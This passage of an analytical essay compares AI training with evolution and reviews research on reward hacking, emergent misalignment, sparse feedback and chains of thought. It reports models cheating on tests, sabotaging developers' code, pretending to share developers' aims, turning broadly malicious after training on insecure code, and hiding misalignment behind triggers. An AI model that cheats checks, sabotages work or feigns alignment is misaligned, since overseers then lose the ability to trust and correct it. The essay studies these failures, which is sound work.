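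For humans, the classification also depends on which loop we look at. Within one lifetime, a brain that learns to seek sugar is faithfully learning a reward that is a poor guide to fitness, which is why Byrnes's story of Ev makes the human case look like a flawed score. But the drift is the gap between what people want and fitness, and it is people who score poorly on fitness.

Failures caused by flawed scores depend even less on a resemblance to evolution. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when developers train systems on a model of human preferences, harder optimization widens the gap between the score and what people wanted. It finds this pattern across several training methods, and also where developers change no weights but generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. If picking from a list is enough to exploit a flawed score,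 the failure doesn't depend on nested learning or gradient descent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which placed language models in small grid worlds built for safety tests, calls reward hacking a structural consequence of optimizing proxies with capable models. Grid worlds are weak evidence for so general a claim, but further reinforcement learning did not correct the failures, as one would expect if the score itself was at fault.

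### Selection on the weights of a language model

Evolution strategies (ES), a form of neuroevolution, keep the training direct but use selection in place of gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with billions of weights. Each round works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight of each copy.
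2. Let every copy answer the training questions, and score its answers.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Change the original weights by

change in *w* = α × the average of *Z* × ε over the copies

Here ε is the list of random numbers that a copy received, *Z* is its rescaled score and α is the size of the step. The update moves the weights towards the random changes of copies that scored above average and away from those of copies that scored below it.

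They compared this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Its update is much the same as the earlier formula for a single scored attempt, with the group's average as the baseline *b*.

Qiu and colleagues tested how GRPO and ES respond to a flawed score by training a Qwen model to give short answers. Each question had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color", and the reward depended only on how close the model's answer came to it in length. Any three characters would score as well as "Red". Without a penalty for moving too far from the original model, GRPO sometimes trained the model to exploit this by producing nonsense symbols. A large enough penalty prevented it. ES used no such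 penalty, and the models it trained never produced nonsense in these runs.

| Method | Average reward | Shift from the original model | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| ES, smaller changes | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
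| ES, larger changes | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The shift is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. The averages exclude the models that hacked the reward.

So the method that resembles selection exploited the flaw less often than the one that uses gradients. Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons. GRPO picks each token partly at random while it explores, which gives it many chances to stumble on a symbol that happens to score well. ES also climbs a smoothed version of the score, the average over all the slightly altered copies:

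*J*(*w*) = E[*R*(*w* + σε)]

where *R* is the reward and σ sets the size of the random changes. Suppose that at one setting of the weights a model answers everything with a symbol and scores 1.0, but that most small changes break the trick, so its neighbours average 0.2. At another setting it gives honest short answers and scores 0.9, and its neighbours average 0.88. Judged one setting at a time, the trick wins. On the smoothed score it loses badly. Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for this explanation is still missing.

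Even if the smoothing explanation is right, smoothing would protect only against tricks that break when the weights change slightly. The habit of running to the right in CoinRun would survive such changes, and so would a taste for sugar. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, with four runs at each setting. It weakens the idea that blind selection is especially prone to exploiting a score, but it doesn't show that ES would learn the intended goal when a robust proxy scores just as well.

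### What blind search changes by accident

Later papers found weaker results for ES relative to reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues had found that it beat every reinforcement learning method they tried on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models, and GRPO scored higher on seven of eight tests. They describe ES as within three or four percentage points of GRPO, but on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B it reached 15.2 per cent against GRPO's 37.6. For the same model, Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8 for ES and at most 14.9 for GRPO. ES did about equally well in both papers, so the results differ mainly because of how well each team got GRPO to work. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*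 (2026) found hardly any difference between the two methods on four tests outside the training data. With one attempt per question, GRPO averaged 45.6 per cent and ES 44.0, while with 32 attempts GRPO averaged 89.0 and ES 89.3.

The side effects differ more. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Its HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO, but under ES it fell about 10 per cent from its best level and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown.

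Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why. Most of a model's weights hardly affect the score on any one task. A gradient leaves those weights nearly alone, but ES changes all of them at random, and 30 scores per round can't tell it which changes mattered. The irrelevant part of the change is a random walk, whose squared length after *T* rounds is about

α² × *d* × *T* / *N*

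where *d* is the number of weights and *N* the number of copies. Their main model has about 4 billion weights. With α = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and 100 rounds, the formula gives a length of about 87. They measured 87.28, against 1.00 for GRPO. So the model reached about the same accuracy, but nearly all the movement of its weights was noise.

This noise resembles genetic drift more than change driven by fitness, because it moves the model in no particular direction, but it can still do harm. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn. Under ES, each round of training changed the model's answers on the other three tasks by an average of 0.53 times as much as on the task it was learning, compared with 0.23 times under GRPO, though the ratio varied a great deal between runs. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO, while instruction-following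 scores rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

Critics of the comparison with evolution are therefore right that gradients make a difference. Gradients change a network much more precisely, so a developer who wants to adjust one habit and leave the rest alone should prefer them. But changing the weights precisely doesn't ensure that the network learns the intended goal. GRPO's small, targeted changes were the ones that led to nonsense answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the direction of the updates changes much more in runs that hack the reward than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking on mathematical problems. That method needs a clean run, so somebody must already know what honest problem-solving looks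 like.

### Insecure code and general malice

Training on given text, with its correction for every token, is the best test of the idea that dense feedback pins behaviour down.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, giving harmful advice and declaring that AI should enslave humans. It misbehaved in about a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions.

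In the control conditions, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes them, the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. Producing insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change. The model's later behaviour depended on whether the code was helpful, as when a programmer writes a security hole for a class, or harmful, as when a programmer slips one into a customer's program.

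This counts against the claim that gradient descent stores only narrow patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares need that claim to argue that a network could behave in a friendly way without a general motive of friendship. GPT-4o had ample capacity to learn a rule such as "write insecure code when someone asks for code". That rule would have fitted the data perfectly without affecting the model's other behavior, but training changed something more general.

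A likely reason is that the model could already write as a malicious person would, because it had read a great deal of fiction, crime reporting and online abuse. Making it do so more often may take a smaller change to the weights than building a new habit limited to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a set of directions in a model's internal activity that carries the effect and exists before the harmful training. When training kept the model from using those directions, 0.024 per cent of its answers were broadly misaligned after two passes through the data, compared with 25.3 per cent after ordinary training.

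The spread has limits, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how similarly the model internally represented various prompts and the training examples before the harmful training. The less similar a prompt was to those examples, the less the training affected the answers to it. This relationship was strong in all twelve settings tested, so a developer could partly predict where the damage would appear. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently. The effect appeared late, when the model had nearly finished learning its training task, and stopping earlier often avoided it.

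Those results are compatible with narrow learning. Most of the open models learned to write insecure code without reliably becoming malicious, and even the susceptible ones learned the narrow task first. But Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and susceptibility when they repeated the work with medical data. Twelve models are too few to extrapolate far, but the trend does not suggest that bigger networks will keep patterns separate just because they have more room to do so.

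Emergent misalignment doesn't fit neatly into either of the two failures. The training examples didn't cover conversations about other subjects, so we can't say the model scored badly there. It added malice that the training neither required nor discouraged. Dense feedback determined the code almost token by token, but the model's other behavior depended on which changes were easiest to make during training.

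### Cheating on tests, and what else it taught

Betley's team wrote the bad examples on purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether something similar could happen in ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that counts as success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own Claude models, choosing ones that could be cheated.

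The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own project, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. None of these other behaviors earned any reward in the coding environments.

The system learned to cheat because the tests rewarded cheating, so in that case it faithfully learned a flawed score. The sabotage is closer to the human drift in that the system acquired tendencies its score had never favoured, though there is no evidence that they would have lowered that score.

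MacDiarmid and colleagues then kept the tests, rewards and learning method the same, but told the model during training that cheating on these tests was acceptable. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The only difference was that cheating no longer meant breaking a rule in that context.

A comparison based only on nesting or feedback density doesn't predict this result, since neither changed. Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action makes the result easier to understand. On this view, training strengthens something like following instructions when a model cheats because it was told it may, but strengthens a willingness to defy instructions when the model believes they forbid cheating. This is an interpretation rather than a finding about the model's internal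 workings, but it also applies to Betley's control with educational code.

Correcting the model afterwards worked less well. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. A few kinds of example had been enough to make the model malicious in many situations, yet the same sort of training made it behave well only in situations like those in the safety examples. More varied safety training did better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model looks well behaved until a trigger appears. Whether a model learns something broad or narrow from gradient descent thus seems to depend on where it starts. Once a model has a general bad tendency, suppressing it in chats may be a smaller change than removing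 it.

The results also depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce reward hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless they were explicitly asked to look for hacks. In separate experiments with training on examples, the tendency to hack carried over to new coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. A finding about one family of networks may not hold for another, which is a reason to hesitate before treating gradient descent as a single process with one characteristic outcome.

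### A model that cheated too much to measure

Cheating remained common in the newest systems in 2026. METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

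The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR normally counts cheating as failure, and that excluding the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

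The episode shows that a recent, heavily trained model often exploits a test when it can, but not how it acquired the habit. Some of the tests in its training may have rewarded cheating, in which case the model learned what a flawed score rewarded and did the same elsewhere. Or its training may have rewarded only honest solutions, and it learned to care about passing by any means. Only the second would parallel drift from fitness. Telling them apart would require examining the training environments, which OpenAI has but which can't be inferred from METR's score. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

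### Automated repair

Developers can train a model further if they don't like what the first round of training produces. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported on AI agents assigned to correct ten known failures in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get around a model's rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on several safety benchmarks, and revised their proposals. They also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

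The agents found a remedy for all ten. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work, and its model Claude did the research. The company says the best methods also worked on safety benchmarks withheld from the agents and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

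This is strong evidence for Christiano's view that AI training resembles breeding more than natural selection. The agents could repeatedly see a failure, change the training and check again, which nothing did for our ancestors. The withheld tests matter most, because they make it less likely that the agents had only taught the models to pass particular benchmarks. However, a model that behaves well only when a conversation looks like a test could still pass them.

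The agents also began with failures that public benchmarks already measured, which helps a great deal, as CoinRun shows. Its agent passed every training level. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of those levels was enough to fix the problem, but only someone who already suspected that the agent was running to the wall rather than to the coin would have known to try it.

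## Whether current AI training is still direct and dense

The CoinRun agents learned from one kind of signal throughout, but developers train a 2026 language model in stages that differ greatly in how much feedback they give. When Pope wrote his essay in 2023, next-token prediction made up most of language model training. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with a pass-or-fail test. They have also trained models to reason at length before answering, and some readers of Pope see this reasoning as a new inner loop.

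### From pretraining to outcome rewards

Pretraining is direct and dense. A language model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so each token could carry about 16 bits if all the options were equally likely. A model well into training can already predict much of the text, so it learns less than that. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits from each token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Fine-tuning on examples works the same way with a smaller set of texts, usually questions with good answers. It corrects the model on every token of the answer, so it is also direct and dense.

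Learning from preferences gives less. People see two answers, A and B, and pick the better one, which supplies at most one bit. Developers then fit a reward model *R*, a second network that gives any answer a score, so that

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*R*(B) − *R*(A)))

and they train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that *R* scores highly. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit for success, calls this score a dense signal. But it is one number for a whole answer of about 500 tokens, which is much less precise than a correction for each token.

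The reward model also puts a separate *R* between people's judgments and the weights, much as the genome's rewards stand between fitness and the brain. Developers fit *R* to the comparisons rather than choosing it by the behaviour it eventually produces, so this is not nested optimization in the full sense. *R* can still differ from what people wanted.

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model makes a long attempt and a program checks the result. Zhang gives lengths from about 500 tokens for easy arithmetic problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that use tools make longer attempts, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering set-up. The usual methods still give every token in such an attempt the same score.

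| Stage | What one piece of feedback covers | Place in the two-by-two table |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One token | Direct, dense |
| Fine-tuning on examples | One token of a chosen answer | Direct, dense |
| Learning from preferences | A whole answer | Direct, fairly sparse, with a learned *R* in between |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | A whole attempt, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | Direct, sparse |

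### At most one bit per attempt

Suppose a model passes a test with probability *p*. Weighting the log₂(1/*p*) bits from a pass and the log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits from a failure by how often each happens gives the average:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, either result gives one bit, so the average, H, is one bit. At *p* = 0.01, a pass gives 6.64 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, so it adds 0.066 bits to the average. A failure gives only 0.0145 bits and adds 0.014, which brings the average to about 0.08 bits. The slope of H is log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is positive below *p* = 0.5 and negative above it, so the average never exceeds one bit.

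If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that comes to at most 0.0001 bits per token, and about 0.000008 when the model passes once in a hundred attempts. Three bits per token is 30,000 times the first figure and about 370,000 times the second. Ord thinks training on tasks that take people an hour or more could require attempts of a million tokens, which would increase the difference to a factor of millions.

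The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, explains why reinforcement learning can't start with an untrained model. Given "The sky is", next-token training shows the model that the next word is "blue". Reinforcement learning shows only that a guess such as "halcyon" was wrong, and the model might need something like 100,000 guesses to find the right word. A low pass rate is also a problem for GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If a model passes a question once in a hundred attempts and the group has 16 attempts, all 16 fail about 85 per cent of the time. Every score then equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

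In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman extended the limit to scores with more than two values. The score is the only part of an update that carries information about what the trainer rewards, so a score with *B* possible values carries at most log₂ *B* bits, or about 3.5 bits for whole-number scores from 0 to 10. Schulman restricts the claim to methods that learn from the score alone. A system that also learned to predict the results of its actions could get much more information from each attempt.

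Schulman's experiments fit this account. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. On mathematics, training an add-on of only 3 million numbers worked as well as training all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model. The run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt it could supply at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts.

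These totals are closer to the low estimates for human evolution than to pretraining. At 2 bits per generation, 100,000 generations of selection would supply 200,000 bits, while pretraining on ten trillion tokens supplies trillions of bits. The evolutionary figure may be far too low, since 2 bits is not a proven limit. But a critic whose only argument is that AI training has richer feedback can't use this stage to support it.

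### What the few bits are about

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, even though it supplies so little information. The essay, which labels itself speculative, suggests that most of pretraining's bits concern incidental details of text, whereas a pass-or-fail bit is entirely about whether the model did the task. It points out that training a model token by token on its own successful attempts supplies far more bits but works less well than reinforcement learning. It also explains that reinforcement learning needs a strong pretrained model because a few bits can adjust abilities that are nearly there but can't teach a language from scratch.

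The essay assumes in a footnote that the reward is perfectly specified. Without that assumption, the same reasoning is less comforting, because a signal that rewards only passing the test rewards exploiting any flaw in the test just as directly.

One bit per attempt may also be enough to shape a motive. The exception to honesty in the earlier example took 30 bits to describe, so a run of 5.3 million attempts could in principle teach many such exceptions if training rewarded them.

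### Correcting the model on its own attempts

Developers can make this stage denser with a second model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt and a teacher model gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token. The student's penalty for a token is

log *p*(student) − log *p*(teacher)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, the penalty is about 4.6. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows how precisely these penalties can locate an error. In its example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The penalties fell mainly on the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed predictably from the earlier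 tokens.

The post also compares the two kinds of feedback directly. Kevin Lu and his colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result to teach the original model, which matched its teacher's performance in under ten updates. Including the savings from shorter attempts and smaller batches, they estimate that the teaching used 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning.

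Several 2026 models end their training this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, before distilling them into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) does the same with six specialists and switches off the task rewards during distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also describes using several teachers, and this method can mix the teachers' corrections with outcome rewards, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

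So the last stage may again be direct and dense, but it teaches the student to copy behaviour that the teachers learned partly from sparse scores. If a coding teacher learned to exploit weak tests, its student gets feedback on every token that pushes it to do the same. Thinking Machines calls the distillation score "unhackable" only in the sense that a good score means the student does what the teacher would probably do.

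### Scoring the steps

Developers can also add feedback by training a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct. A common reward is the logarithm of that estimate, so a step judged 90 per cent likely to be right loses 0.1 points and one judged 10 per cent likely loses 2.3. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a reliable test of the final answer is hard to cheat but doesn't show which steps helped, while a process reward model scores each step but makes errors because its judgments are learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model scored this way may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

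Step scores can also change the target. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares a model's steps with those in a worked solution, so a correct solution by an unusual route could lose points. To limit such problems, developers can combine the two kinds of reward:

*R* = λ × (score for the steps) + (1 − λ) × (score for the answer)

but the more weight they give the steps, the more any fault in the step score matters.

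*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate judge. A failed program often returns an error message, such as a division by zero on line 73. The method shows this message to the model that wrote the program and recalculates the probability of every token in the failed attempt. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the tokens whose probability fell. On competitive programming, an 8-billion-weight model trained this way reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, against 41.2 with an improved form of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. After five hours of training on biology questions, however, the same model scored 56.8 per cent with the new method and 59.9 with GRPO.

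An error message adds information beyond pass or fail. But Hübotter and colleagues also tested their method with scores alone, using successful attempts as hints for failed ones. In those tests, the outside world supplied at most one bit per attempt. The model used its own knowledge to spread that bit over thousands of tokens, which made the feedback more precise without adding information about what the developers wanted. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that, under one assumption, the per-token values add up to the logarithm of how much more likely the feedback becomes once the attempt is known.

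All of these methods are limited in how well they can locate a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) finds that earlier self-distillation methods can miss the delayed consequences of an early decision. Zhang proves that if something unrecorded influenced both the actions and the results, a written record of them may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. His survey found 56 methods for assigning credit more finely, which suggests that the problem attracts a lot of work and remains unsolved. *How Much, Then Where* (August 2026) still describes a single outcome at the end as almost the only supervision that agents get. It adds that under a common way of averaging, an action that takes more tokens to write changes the weights more than an equally good short one.

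### Learning from the prompt

Feedback is therefore no longer dense throughout training. It is harder to say whether training is still direct, because language models also learn while in use, without any change to their weights. If a prompt gives three invented words with their meanings, a model can use them correctly in its answer. Brown and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, and described it as the inner loop of a nested process whose outer loop is pretraining.

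Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how literal that description can be. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and then a new *x*, and the task is to predict its *y*. A learner could look for a number *W* such that *y* = *Wx*. If it starts from *W* = 0 and takes one gradient step on half the squared error, it predicts

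η × Σ *y*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ × *x*)

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new *x* of 3 and η = 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, the right answer. The formula is also a weighted sum of the earlier *y* values, with more weight where *x*ᵢ matches *x*. Attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from earlier tokens, calculate such sums. Von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified attention layers on such problems and found that they behaved almost exactly like gradient descent.

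This shows that gradient descent can produce an inner learner that nobody designed. The networks were small and the problems artificial, so a large language model may not learn from every prompt in the same way. Pope's first condition for repeating evolution was that developers deliberately build an inner learner, and Mowshowitz objected that an accidental one would be no safer.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* takes the comparison furthest, matching gradient descent with human evolution and in-context learning with a human lifetime. Evolution and pretraining are slow and use enormous amounts of experience, while people and prompted models can learn from a handful of examples. Buckman also gives two reasons to doubt the comparison. The genome is too small to match the number of weights in a large model, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable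 than a newborn.

Those doubts matter a great deal for values, because nesting separates what a mind wants from the outer standard that shaped it only to the extent that the inner learning determines those wants. A newborn has nearly all of that learning ahead of her, while a language model has been through pretraining and several further stages before it receives its first prompt. Pretraining also corrects the model on every token, including those it predicts while still learning from a passage, whereas natural selection acted only on the results of whole lives. At least during pretraining, in-context learning is therefore both nested and dense, like meta-learning.

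### Long chains of thought

Outcome training makes feedback less direct and dense. A commenter on Pope's first post asked whether the trend towards long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, should make people take the evolution analogy more seriously again. The commenter thought that very long chains on hard problems came close to meeting Pope's conditions, since a model can try ideas, notice mistakes and change course for thousands of tokens before it receives any score.

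The comparison between evolution and AI training is weakest on how much inner activity happens between updates. Pope estimated 1.2 billion brain updates for each update of the genome. A reasoning chain of 10,000 tokens has about 120,000 times fewer steps, and one of a million tokens still has 1,200 times fewer. The comparison is stronger on supervision, because a test of the final answer doesn't measure how the model reached it.

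Another commenter replied with two differences. First, a model keeps its weights between attempts, including what they contain about human values, so it doesn't start each chain the way a baby starts life. Second, training can update the model on the contents of the chain, whereas evolution could not write what an animal saw or thought into its offspring's genome. The commenter also said it was unclear what counts as a lifetime. If it is a single chain, the model had nearly all its values at the start. If it is all the chains in a training run, it is an ordinary case of direct training.

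The second difference holds even if the grader never reads the reasoning. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. The usual reason for such a policy is that a model penalized for its visible thoughts may learn to hide them. But the grader only supplies the score *r*. Written out token by token, the earlier update for a single scored attempt is

change in *w* = η × (*r* − *b*) × Σ ∇ log *p*(*a*ₜ)

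where *p*(*a*ₜ) is the probability of token *t* given everything before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens that the model wrote, in the chain as well as the answer. Suppose a model thinks "I can make the test pass without fixing the bug", does so, and gets a score of 1. The update makes that thought more likely too, although no grader ever saw it.

The reply is right that training reaches the inner process in a way that selection never could. A woman's reasoning about how to raise her children may have affected how many survived, but it didn't change the genes she passed on. But under outcome rewards, the update strengthens whatever reasoning came before a success, good or bad. Developers could add feedback by grading the reasoning itself, but the model might then learn to write thoughts that please the grader, and developers couldn't trust those thoughts as evidence of what it was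 doing. Under its policy, OpenAI gives up some of this feedback to protect that evidence.

The commenter who gave this reply expected developers to move to reasoning that people can't read, because ordinary language is unlikely to be the best medium for every problem. Updates could still pass through such reasoning, but developers would find it harder to tell what those updates had strengthened.

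### Outer loops that design the learner

In all these stages, people choose the learning rule. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a machine to find one. Their system, DiscoRL, trains many game-playing agents at once. A second network takes in what an agent did and what happened next, and sets the targets towards which the agent's weights should move. An outer loop adjusts this second network so that the agents it trains collect more reward.

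In the earlier notation, the second network is *g*, the genome, and the agent's weights are *w*. This is true bi-level optimization, and the search had considerable freedom because the agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody fixed in advance. The rule it found on 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games and also did well on games the search had not used. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view, since he expected searches for learning algorithms to take too much computation and thought people would design the algorithms themselves. But these agents were far smaller than a language model, for which each trial of a new rule would take much more computation.

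DiscoRL differs from evolution mainly in its outer feedback. It calculates how a change in the rule would affect an agent's later reward, and can repeat this calculation many times within one agent's training. But it measures success by game scores, which are as exploitable when they guide the outer loop as when they guide an agent directly.

AI systems are also starting to do the work of the engineers, whom Byrnes compared to natural selection. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure covers research in general, so it doesn't measure how often Claude chose the rewards or data for a new model. The automated researchers that repaired alignment failures did make such choices.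 They ran an outer loop, trying training methods and keeping those that did well on benchmarks.

### Which causes of the drift return?

Sparse feedback has partly returned. A model trained on month-long projects would still get at most one bit of feedback from each pass-or-fail result, even as it did more work between results. That moves training closer to evolution on both dimensions of the two-by-two table, because there is less feedback per step and more room for an inner process to diverge from the training objective. But sparse feedback explains less of the human drift than critics suggest. Singh's simulated agents acquired proxies even though the search had exact feedback on their fitness, and the fox breeders got the temperament they wanted with only a few bits of feedback per generation.

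Current training also uses a separate *R* again, in the form of reward models, process reward models and teachers that stand in for human judgment. Like the inborn reward for sweetness, it can keep rewarding something after the reason for rewarding it has gone. Unlike a genome, it can be replaced by developers between training runs or during one.

Humans evolved without a concept of genetic fitness, but models still have the relevant concepts when reinforcement learning begins, because it starts from pretrained weights. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning can move those weights only a short distance, so it probably leaves most of what the model knows about honesty or harm in place. The essay adds that a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a lot.

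Much then depends on who oversees training. Developers watch over it, as nobody did over human evolution, but each of these changes makes that harder. Attempts become too long for people to read, and the reasoning may stop being readable. An AI system that designs training can check far more of it than people can, and would be a real improvement on natural selection if its goals matched theirs. If its goals had already drifted, it could choose rewards that passed the drift on to its successors.
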